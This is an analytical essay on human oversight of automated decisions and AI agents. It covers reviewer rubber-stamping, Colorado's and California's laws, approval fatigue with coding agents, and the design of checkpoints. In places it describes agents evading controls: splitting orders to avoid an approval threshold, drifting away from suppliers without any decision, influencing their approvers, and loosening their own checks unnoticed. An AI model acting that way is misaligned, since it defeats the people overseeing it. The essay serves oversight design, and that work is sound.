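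The best-known figure for time per case comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses the company accepted for it, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing fifty refusals took ten seconds. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and that patients had already received the care.

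Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short can show that no review took place. But a manager can also open a file and leave it unread, so a longer time isn't proof of a review.

An average also doesn't show how a reviewer divided her time. The warehouse manager's twenty minutes for forty names averages thirty seconds each, but she might have spent ten seconds on each of 39 names and thirteen and a half minutes on the other one, which could be sensible if that was the only doubtful case. An inspector therefore needs the time for each file and a log of which documents she opened. If she never opened the rota, she could not have found the move to the heavy-goods aisle, however long she took. Once managers know about the log, though, some will open all the documents without reading them.

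### How often reviewers disagree

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and staff can correct its assessments. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that they disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases.

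These low override rates may reflect rubber-stamping, which Polish critics blamed on lack of time and fear of supervisors, or excellent software that reviewers rarely have reason to overrule. To interpret the rate, an inspector has to know how often the software is wrong. Suppose a careful manager catches every error and never rejects a correct recommendation. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the chance that she would approve forty in a row is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so such a run is suspicious. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 67%, and the inspector can learn almost nothing from the run.

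The error rate is often impossible to observe. If prison staff accept a high risk score and keep a man in prison, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended outside.

A legislator who responds by requiring a minimum override rate would make matters worse. A manager who must reject 5% of recommendations can achieve a healthy-looking override rate without reading any of them, by picking two of the forty names at random each Monday. If two of the forty are wrong each week, she will on average reject one wrong recommendation every ten weeks.

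### Planting cases with known answers

An employer or inspector can test whether a low override rate reflects good software or an idle reviewer by inserting recommendations known to be wrong. Suppose managers at two warehouses each see 1,000 recommendations and reject ten, an override rate of 1%. At the first warehouse, the software made ten mistakes and the manager caught them all. At the second, it made 100 and the manager caught ten. If each company then inserts 50 wrong recommendations, the first manager should catch nearly all of them and the second about five.

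The results also give an estimate of how many real mistakes got through. If a manager catches a share *c* of the planted errors, and *x* of the real recommendations she rejects prove to be wrong, the software probably made about *x* ÷ *c* mistakes. For the second manager, that is about 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 mistakes, of which she missed about 90. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and there are a fair number of them. With only twenty planted errors, a manager who catches five has a measured rate of 25%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

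Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Testing managers who decide on dismissals takes more preparation. The software has to hold back the dismissal letter if the manager approves a planted case. A manager who knows her staff will also recognise an invented worker. The company has to plant some correct recommendations too, because otherwise a manager who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

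The test measures different things depending on which kind of error the company plants. A faulty scanner tests whether the manager reads the scan logs, but only a change of aisle tests whether she looks at the rota. A company that writes its own test has a reason to choose errors that are easy to spot, so a regulator would do better to keep its own stock of cases or have an outsider write them.

### Colorado's presumption

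California's SB 947 doesn't require any such test. Colorado instead specifies what evidence a company must have about an individual decision. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

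*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's Act with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's regulations don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's Act covers systems whose output helps to "make, guide or assist" an important decision about someone in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and public benefits. The output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

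An inspector cannot observe whether a score influenced a manager's thinking. Colorado deals with this by presuming that a system's output mattered unless the company proves otherwise. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's commentary that quotes the adopted text, the presumption applies when a system gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the company reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process".

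The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- She made an independent review of "substantial information" other than the output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review.
- She knew the subject well enough.

Evidence that the company decided differently from the output also counts. In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. He can't rebut it if he simply hires the person at the top of the list.

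Interviews after the knee-scan experiment suggest that people often don't notice when software has misled them. A manager's sincere statement that she ignored the score is therefore weak evidence, so it makes sense for a regulator to ask what else she looked at.

The wording also gives companies a reason to withhold the score until the manager has decided, since the presumption depends on her seeing it before or during the decision. That would be a welcome side effect, because people rely less on software when they make their own decision first. It would help less in the warehouse, where the software chooses which forty files reach the manager, because she would know from the list alone that it had rated all forty workers too slow.

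If the company's rebuttal succeeds, the Act doesn't cover the decision. A worker whose manager reviewed her file properly therefore has no right under the Act to an explanation or a second review. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves the same gap. If the rebuttal fails, the worker has both rights, but the failure doesn't mean that the company treated her unfairly.

### The second review

If the Act applies and the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then request more information, which the company must supply within 15 days, or ask for a human review. The company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. A picker dismissed on 1 March might not learn until 31 March that a score played a part. If she asked for a review that day, she could expect an answer by 15 May, after two and a half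 months without pay.

The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. She must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. The company must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years. The state's August proposal was more specific and, according to the law firm Ogletree, also covered the reviewer's independence and knowledge of the subject. Independence matters in the warehouse because the manager could otherwise be asked to review a decision she made herself with a click.

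This second review could save the picker's job. She can tell the reviewer about the heavy-goods aisle, and the reviewer has to consider it.

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. Without this ban, a second model might repeat the first one's mistake, or a reviewer could use a chatbot to produce convincing reasons for a decision she hadn't considered. Written reasons are much weaker evidence of thought now that software can write them in seconds. But if the ban also covers gathering documents, each contested dismissal in the warehouse would take 55 minutes to review instead of 15. A regulator could allow software to fetch documents but forbid it to summarise or assess them. Inspectors would find either version hard to enforce, since a reviewer can consult a chatbot on her own phone.

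The Act requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company can refuse some requests. The adopted rules spell out when, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The state's August proposal included a presumption in favour of review when a decision denies someone a basic need, as MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes. If a tenant lost her home, for example, the landlord would have to show that a review wasn't commercially reasonable. The presumption works only if people can tell what a basic need is. In *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association of securities firms, asked the state to define the term narrowly and exclude lending, though someone who can't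 get a loan to repair the car she drives to work might consider that loan a basic need.

Nobody can enforce any of this yet. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court in April 2026. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December.

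### What businesses and consumer groups wanted

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the presumption because a decision may match a score for other reasons. In October the draft still relied partly on whether the output was "consistent with the outcome". Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) said this test penalised accuracy, since a trained reviewer who reaches the right answer independently will usually agree with a good tool. He also thought it would discourage companies from having people review decisions.

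He is right that agreement proves little, for the same reason that a low override rate proves little. But the company has the evidence of how its manager worked, and a rejected applicant has none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* had asked for objective signs that a person had been meaningfully involved, such as authority to consider other factors and reject a recommendation. The state met much of that request by keeping the presumption and letting companies rebut it.

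Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an income threshold, because these exercise no discretion of their own. A general exemption of this kind would be a mistake, because Robodebt's unlawful income averaging was also a fixed formula set by people.

The objection about time is stronger. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to the original evidence and set up records of their work. The rules were adopted 43 days before the Act's start. Crenshaw asked for twelve months, or for staged deadlines. The state replied that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement doesn't bind anyone, and that the state had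 not defined the terms or published an estimate of what compliance would cost. The court order in xAI's case gives companies some extra time, but they can't know how much.

Consumer groups, by contrast, pushed for stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified for them at the October hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made the most practical suggestion in a comment that appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. She asked for records of what reviewers considered, and for reasons specific enough for the affected person to investigate what went wrong. With such a record, the picker could see that nobody had opened the rota.

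### Burdens of proof and penalties

SB 947 and Colorado's Act both shift the burden of proof to the company, but at different points and with different results.

| | California's SB 947 | Colorado's Act and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| What shifts the burden | Someone shows that the employer used a system | The company saw a score or similar output before or during the decision |
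| What the company must prove | That it obeyed the Act | That the decider reviewed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise |
| If it can't | A penalty of $500 per violation | The Act applies, so it owes an explanation and, on request, a review where commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | The attorney general, after giving the company 60 days to put things right |

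California's reversed burden is simpler and covers more cases, because it applies as soon as someone shows that the employer used a system. But SB 947 doesn't specify what would count as proof that a person corroborated a dismissal. Colorado lists the kinds of evidence that count, and California's Labor Commissioner could borrow that list for guidance.

At $500 each, the penalties for forty uncorroborated dismissals would cost the warehouse $20,000. Reviewing the forty files for 15 minutes each would take ten hours, or $400 if the manager's time costs $40 an hour. Skipping the reviews therefore saves the company money only if the chance of a penalty for each violation is below 2%. Catching even 2% of violations is hard when an investigation costs the state roughly $18,000 and a token approval looks like a real one.

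Colorado's cure period further reduces the risk for a first offender, because a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of a notice may pay nothing.

### When a penalty is too high

A legislator might respond by making the penalty very large, but whether that helps depends on what the company is penalised for. A higher penalty for failing to carry out reviews makes reviewing more attractive, but a high enough penalty for each unfair dismissal that gets through can make it pointless to review anything.

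A small calculation with invented figures shows why. As in the earlier example, 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong, and the manager catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overturns 4% of the correct ones. Each review costs $10, and keeping a slow worker costs the company $2,000. The company pays the penalty every time it dismisses someone unfairly, and it chooses the cheapest of three policies. The table gives the expected cost per recommendation.

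| Penalty per unfair dismissal | Approve everything unread | Review each case | Reject everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25 | $96 | $1,900 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $1,086 | $1,900 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $2,086 | $1,900 |

At $500, the company saves money by approving everything. At $100,000, it does best to reject everything, because the manager still misses two wrong recommendations in five and each miss is ruinous. Review is cheapest only when the penalty lies between about $2,900 and $90,700. If *P* is the penalty, *r* the cost of a review, *K* the cost of keeping a slow worker, and *e*, *c* and *f* the three rates as before, the condition is

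(*r* + (1 − *e*)*fK*) ÷ *ec* < *P* < ((1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)*K* − *r*) ÷ *e*(1 − *c*)

The upper limit depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. Suppose the company gives her the rota and the worker's statement. Each review then takes 55 minutes and costs $37, but she catches 90% of the wrong recommendations, and the range widens to between about $2,500 and $357,000. A legislator who wants severe penalties for bad outcomes should therefore first make sure that reviewers can get the evidence they need.

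Workers would probably be glad if a reviewer rejected every recommendation to dismiss them. A frightened reviewer who refused all the benefits or repeat prescriptions that software recommended would do much more harm.

The calculation assumes that the company knows all the rates, always has to pay, and cares only about money. Companies seldom know how many errors their reviewers miss, and a manager worried about her own job may reject far more cases than her employer would like. The calculation also ignores that a company will plant easy errors, or stop planting them, if an inspector can fine it for every planted error its manager misses. A regulator could promise not to penalize a company for its test results as long as the company corrects the weakness they reveal.

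### A thousand recommendations a day

Suppose the warehouse company has opened more sites, and its software now makes 1,000 recommendations a day about dismissals, warnings and shifts. If a person spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 250 hours a day. That would occupy about 36 people for seven hours each and cost $10,000 at $40 an hour. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take a little over eight hours and cost about $330. A law that requires human review but doesn't specify how long it must take permits both, and a company that does the 15-minute reviews will pay thirty times as much as a competitor that does the 30-second ones.

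Most companies would settle somewhere in between if they sorted the recommendations first. Of the 1,000, say 20 are dismissals, 180 are written warnings and 800 are shift changes. Spending half an hour on each dismissal takes 10 hours, and five minutes on each warning takes another 15. Checking one shift change in twenty, at three minutes each, adds two more. The total is 27 hours of work, enough for about four people.

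The rule can't work until someone has made all of those choices and several others. The answers below are one possible set for the warehouse.

| Choice | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which recommendations need a decision | All dismissals and warnings, and a random 5% of shift changes |
| Who decides | A manager from another site, after the shift supervisor has supplied the facts |
| What she must look at | Scan logs, the rota and the worker's own statement |
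| When she sees the score | After she has written down her provisional view |
| How much time she has | Half an hour for a dismissal and five minutes for a warning, on average |
| What she may do | Reject a recommendation without asking her superior, with no effect on her bonus |
| What the company records | Documents opened, both views, her reasons for any change, and time per file |
| How anyone tests her | 100 planted cases a year, half of them wrong, written by an outsider |
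| What happens if she does badly | More evidence or training first, then another reviewer |
| What the worker can do | See the reasons and ask a second person to look again within two weeks |
| What a breach costs, and who pays | A fixed sum for each missing review, paid by the company |

A legislature needn't settle all of these. The trigger, the reviewer's powers, the worker's rights and the penalty affect what people are owed, so they belong in the statute. A regulator is better placed to set the records and the test, which it will have to revise as companies find ways around them. It is harder to decide who should set the minutes per file. An employer knows its files best but has the strongest reason to pick a low number, so a regulator could let it propose one and then check it against the planted cases. If managers who spend five minutes on a warning miss half the planted errors, and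 those who spend ten miss a tenth, the regulator has a reason to require ten. The 180 warnings would then take 30 hours a day instead of 15, and the company would need two more people.

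## Whether decision points can be fixed in advance for AI agents

The warehouse's dismissal software follows the same sequence every Monday, so a legislator can require a human decision at a known step. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. It chooses its own steps, which may differ each time it gets the same task.

Suppose the company also has an agent that buys everything the warehouse needs. The agent reads stock levels, compares prices, writes to suppliers, places orders and pays invoices, and takes about 2,000 such actions a day. A manager must approve any order above 10,000 euros. The agent needs 36,000 euros' worth of pallets and places four orders of 9,000 euros because smaller orders arrive sooner, so no manager has to approve them. Human buyers split orders too, but they usually know they are avoiding the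 rule, and their employer can discipline them for it. The agent may not have meant to avoid the rule, and it can split hundreds of orders before anyone checks.

Some decisions never appear as a distinct step. Suppose an AI agent moves a company's orders for boxes, a few at a time over the spring, from a local firm to a cheaper one abroad. By June the local firm has lost its largest customer, though nobody decided to drop it. A rule that only a human may end a supplier's contract would not have applied, because no contract ended.

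### Four places for the human decision

A drafter can require a human decision on each action, on certain classes of action, on the agent's plan, or on the limits within which the agent works. The times in the table are invented, but they show how much the four options differ.

| What the person approves | In the purchasing example | Her time per week | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | All 2,000 actions a day, at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | Anything she approves without reading |
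| Classes of action | Payments, contracts and messages to outsiders, 60 a day at 3 minutes each | 15 hours | A large decision made up of small, permitted actions |
| The plan | A list of intended purchases every Monday | 1 hour | Changes the agent makes after Monday |
| The limits | A monthly budget, a list of suppliers and a maximum share for each | Half an hour | Bad purchases within the limits |

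A rule that a human must approve every action is the easiest to write, because nobody has to decide in advance which actions need approval. But approving them all takes two full-time managers, and even a careful manager would see four ordinary pallet orders and miss that together they make up one purchase of 36,000 euros.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests requiring a person's approval for three classes of action: high-stakes ones, irreversible ones such as payments and deletions, and unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could add other classes, such as purchases above a certain amount. One of the framework's case studies describes Dayos, a software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake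 would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It may not act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

These classes resemble the ones regulators use to rank decisions by what is at stake, but an agent can stay within every class and still do something nobody approved. A drafter can partly prevent this with running totals. If all orders from one supplier within 30 days count as one order, the second pallet order takes the total to 18,000 euros and goes to the manager. A similar rule could catch the switch to a new box supplier, for example by requiring approval when any supplier's share falls by half within a quarter, but somebody has to think of that rule before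 the spring.

A person who approves a plan sees the whole purchase at once. The pallets appear as a single line on Monday's list, and she can ask why the local box maker is missing. IMDA advises letting people edit a complex plan before the agent starts, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. But plans go out of date. If the pallet supplier runs out of stock on Wednesday, the agent may turn to a firm that nobody has checked. The rule therefore has to specify which changes need new approval, as it would for a swarm of drones whose targets scatter after launch.

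Limits apply whatever steps the agent chooses. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, caps expense claims and sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision a month and does not approve individual payments. An inspector can test this by attempting a forbidden transfer. But the ceiling includes a buffer above total base salaries. If salaries come to a million euros and the buffer is 5%, the agent can overpay by 50,000 euros without exceeding the ceiling.

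US law already has something similar for medical devices. As Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a manufacturer can have the federal regulator approve a plan for future software changes, along with the method for testing them, and then make those changes without seeking approval for each one.

A company can combine the four. For purchasing, limits probably suit everyday supplies, with a weekly plan and separate approval for new suppliers and long contracts.

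### How often people approve what an agent asks

Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026.

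A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so it also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. The website Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

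Suppose 10 of the agent's 10,000 weekly actions are harmful. If the purchasing manager did as badly and caught only 5% of them, she would spend 83 hours a week to stop, on average, one harmful action every two weeks.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through permission requests by reflex. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as realising from a plan that they want something else. Either way, users who reject a plan are making a decision, which can't be said of most clicks on permission requests.

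Users' role also changes as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they move from being a gate to being a switch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the gradual shift to growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked.

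In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, though not for large enterprises. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Cursor, which makes a rival product, finds that its similar check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When an action is blocked, the agent gets an explanation and can try a safer step, so only about 7% of conversations lead to an interruption.

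Both companies benefit when agents run without interruption, and Anthropic advertises that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. Its testers may also have been less careful than people responsible for a real system would be. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to ignore. A law that required a person to approve every action would impose the weaker check and might discourage companies from paying for the stronger one.

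The stronger check still missed 116 dangerous commands, and under it no one is accountable to the affected supplier or worker for the decision. A regulator could let software screen routine actions but require a human to decide on those that affect other people. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already works this way. He uses the automated check for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

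### One final sign-off or repeated questions

A drafter also has to decide whether the agent asks once or keeps asking. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, analyse this with an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can put a question to an outside source, called an oracle, and continue with the answer. In their account the person is the oracle. A question to her is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely stopping the machine doesn't count as an output. They distinguish three arrangements:

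- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real question. The person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In an endpoint action, the machine asks one real question at the end, and her answer is the output.
- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real question, and nobody fixes the number beforehand.

On this account, a manager who can only approve or reject a payment is doing trivial monitoring, even though no payment is made without her approval. If the agent shows her three suppliers and she picks one, she performs an endpoint action. In involved interaction, the agent might tell her that the usual supplier has a new owner, ask whether that matters, and use her answer to decide what to look into next.

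Chiodo and colleagues also show why a fixed list of decision points gives a person less influence than it seems to. If the questions are settled in advance, the machine could present them all at the end as a single question. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰, or about a million, options. No human could make that choice in one go, so presenting the questions in stages still helps in practice, but the person can decide only the questions on the list.

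An endpoint action also concentrates the risk in one moment. At Notre-Dame, a person had to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade, a rule meant to prevent false alarms. When fire broke out in the cathedral's attic in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that did not specify where the fire was. An employee on his third day sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Staff followed the rule, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

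Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least an endpoint action where the stakes are high, and ideally involved interaction. But they think that giving a person more influence over the result unavoidably makes it harder to establish who caused a failure, even with a full log, because each answer the person gives changes what the machine does next.

That drawback seems less serious for many legal purposes than they suggest. A court deciding whether to blame the purchasing manager has to know whether the agent told her about the supplier's new owner and what she replied. A log can record both, so the court doesn't have to reconstruct everything the agent might have done. A drafter could therefore require a few fixed approvals and require the company to configure the agent to ask when it meets something the approvals don't cover.

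### What an agent's own records can't settle

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) starts with a judgment someone has to make and identifies each place where it needs information or authority from outside the system, called an anchor. A designer should first ask what the judgment needs and whether the system's own record contains it, then who should check and how often, and finally who may change the goal.

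If two situations leave exactly the same record but only one of them is acceptable, nobody who reads only the record can tell them apart. An AI purchasing agent's log, for example, may look the same whether an invoice came from the real supplier or from a fraudster with a convincing letterhead. Adding a second monitor that reads the same log doesn't help. A person or another program has to call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

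This gives regulators a way to choose decision points without knowing the agent's steps. They can require an outside check wherever the record isn't enough to determine whether an action is right. Software can do some of these checks without a person, for example by looking up a company register. AI agents have sometimes tried to influence the people who approve their requests, which is another reason for approvers to have a source of information besides the agent.

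Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart the checks may be. If each unit of work is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were right, a run of *L* units is entirely right with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. If the company wants that probability to be at least *τ*, the longest permissible run is

*L* = ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*, rounded down

Suppose each purchase has a 99% chance of being right, and the company wants a 90% chance (*τ*) that all the purchases between two checks are right. It must check after every 10 purchases. If the agent improves to 99.9%, it can make 105 purchases between checks. A rule that fixed the interval at 10 would soon waste most of the checker's time, so it is better to fix *τ* and use tests of the agent to set the interval.

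The quality of the checks matters more than their spacing. In the paper's example, an agent takes 100 steps, each 95% reliable, with a check every 13 steps. If each check corrects 99% of the runs that contain an error, the risk that any of the eight checks leaves one uncorrected is at most 3.8%. If each check corrects only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, that limit rises to almost 99%. In the same example, a single check at the end with a 99% success rate would leave an error in only about 1% of cases, because there is only one chance to miss something. But a check at the end comes too late to stop a payment that nobody can recover. Li and colleagues therefore also require checks before serious irreversible actions, wherever those fall in the sequence.

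The last question, who may change the goal, is about authority. The purchasing agent may be able to work out that dropping local suppliers would save 4%, but the company's owners or managers have the authority to decide whether keeping them is worth more than that. Li and colleagues conclude that human judgment is a structural requirement for any AI that serves human purposes. This follows partly from their definition of the subject, which assumes that the goal's authority comes from people or their institutions. The conclusion is still useful to a drafter, because a change of goal is a decision point no matter how the agent chooses its steps.

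### Proposals from Singapore, the UK and California

Singapore's framework is the most detailed official answer so far, but it is non-binding guidance. The government launched it in January, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than sixty companies. The framework acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so it asks organisations to choose significant checkpoints and audit the people who approve actions there. Suggested measures include how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond.

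IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default if an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy, or if the human supervisor is unreachable. Suppose a purchasing agent is prompted to accept a five-year exclusivity clause on a supplier's website, and the company has never considered such clauses. The agent would have to wait for a person. This default makes an incomplete list of decision points safe, but it causes delays whenever circumstances change. It works only if the software can recognise that an action is new, and it doesn't suit systems that are dangerous to stop. IMDA also prefers limits that the system enforces to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or forget.

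In the UK, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, published in January 2026, advised organisations to consider how people could meaningfully intervene in agents' decisions. In May the ICO (2026) announced plans for dedicated guidance on agents. It then ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). One of the six themes was automated decisions about people, and the answers will inform the guidance and the statutory code on automated decisions. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

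The ICO will have to settle which of an agent's many actions counts as the decision. The UK's safeguards apply to significant decisions about a person, so most purchasing falls outside them. But if the agent gradually stops booking a self-employed courier, he loses his income without any single refusal he could contest. Treating the combined effect over a few months as one decision would give him something to challenge.

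A much blunter California proposal, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833, covered state agencies that run critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. The text in CalMatters' *SB 833* would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the AI carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would instead have reviewed the system's actions periodically.

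The bill did not become law. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in 2025, but the Assembly's appropriations committee held it that August and, according to GovBuddy's *SB 833*, again on 13 August 2026. The two-year session has since ended. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the technology companies that opposed the bill mainly disliked its incident reporting system, which McNerney agreed to remove. The requirement for human approval seems to have met much less resistance.

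The phrase "any plan or action" covers two very different points for human approval, one when a plan is made and the other before each action. If an agency has to approve every action, software that balances an electricity grid can't do its job, so the exception for cases where approval is too disruptive would apply to the fast systems that are hardest to oversee. The people responsible for approving actions would also have decided whether approval was too disruptive. Htin criticises such laws for requiring people to be present without giving them the capacity to oversee anything. A better draft might have let the grid software act within limits that engineers approve each season, and required a person to approve any planned disconnection of a hospital or a whole district.

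### Decisions inside AI companies

AI companies face the same problem in their own research, where agents do a growing share of the work. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI now generates 75% of its new code, which engineers approve. An agent that designs and runs experiments may start hundreds in a week, most of which waste only some computing time if they fail. Having a person review each one would achieve little. But a few decisions have much larger consequences, and a regulator might reserve those for people.

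| Decision | Why a person might have to make it | How agents could make it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | It is expensive and may produce a model with unexpected abilities | Several smaller runs that continue training the same model |
| Using a new model for the company's own research | The model can do harm before anyone outside knows it exists | A routine update that switches the agents to it |
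| Releasing a model | Outsiders come to depend on it, and nobody can recall published copies | A test that gradually admits more users |
| Loosening the checks on agents | Every other safeguard may depend on them | One changed setting among thousands |
| Changing the aim of the research | Only people with authority should choose it | A series of experiments that each move a little further from the original aim |

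A training run is the easiest of these decision points to define, because a company can measure the computing it uses. Any threshold has to apply to all the computing used to train one model. Otherwise a company could split the training into four runs, each at 40% of the threshold, and use 160% of it without needing approval. Regulators would also have to revise the threshold regularly, since better methods let companies train equally capable models with less computing.

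Releasing a model is a single, recognisable act, like a dismissal or a missile launch. Li and colleagues say a human should sign off on the release of safety-critical engineering wherever the governing rules require someone to answer for it. For research agendas, they say AI may analyse and advise, but people must set the goal. However, a rule that covers only release would come too late if the company's agents had already used the model for months to build its successor.

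Existing law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It does not require a named person to decide whether to train or release a model. Of the state's 2026 bills on human approval, SB 947 concerns dismissals and discipline, and SB 833 would have covered AI companies' models only when a state agency used them to run infrastructure.

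Companies could fairly object that a law requiring only that a human decide on training runs and releases would change nothing, because their executives already do. The law would add something if it also specified who decides and on what basis. It could require a named officer to sign, protect her if she refuses, and list what she must have read. If agents wrote the safety tests, ran them and summarised the results, she would be relying entirely on the system's own record, which Li and colleagues show can be insufficient. At least some of the tests should therefore come from people or organisations outside the project.

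Companies can also argue that a fixed list will go out of date as research methods change, and that a delay helps competitors who face no such rule. The first argument supports a short list that a regulator can amend. The second is weaker when decisions are this rare. If a company makes six such decisions a year and the officer spends a week on each, the reviews take six weeks of one person's time. Any delay to the company depends on whether the officer can start before the model is finished.

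Decisions to loosen the checks on agents are harder to reserve for humans, because they may look like ordinary maintenance. The company could store the agents' computing budgets, access rights and monitoring rules in a separate system that the agents can read but not change, and require two people to approve and sign every change to it. An inspector could then compare the list of changes with the signatures, and test whether the system refuses a change attempted with an agent's credentials.
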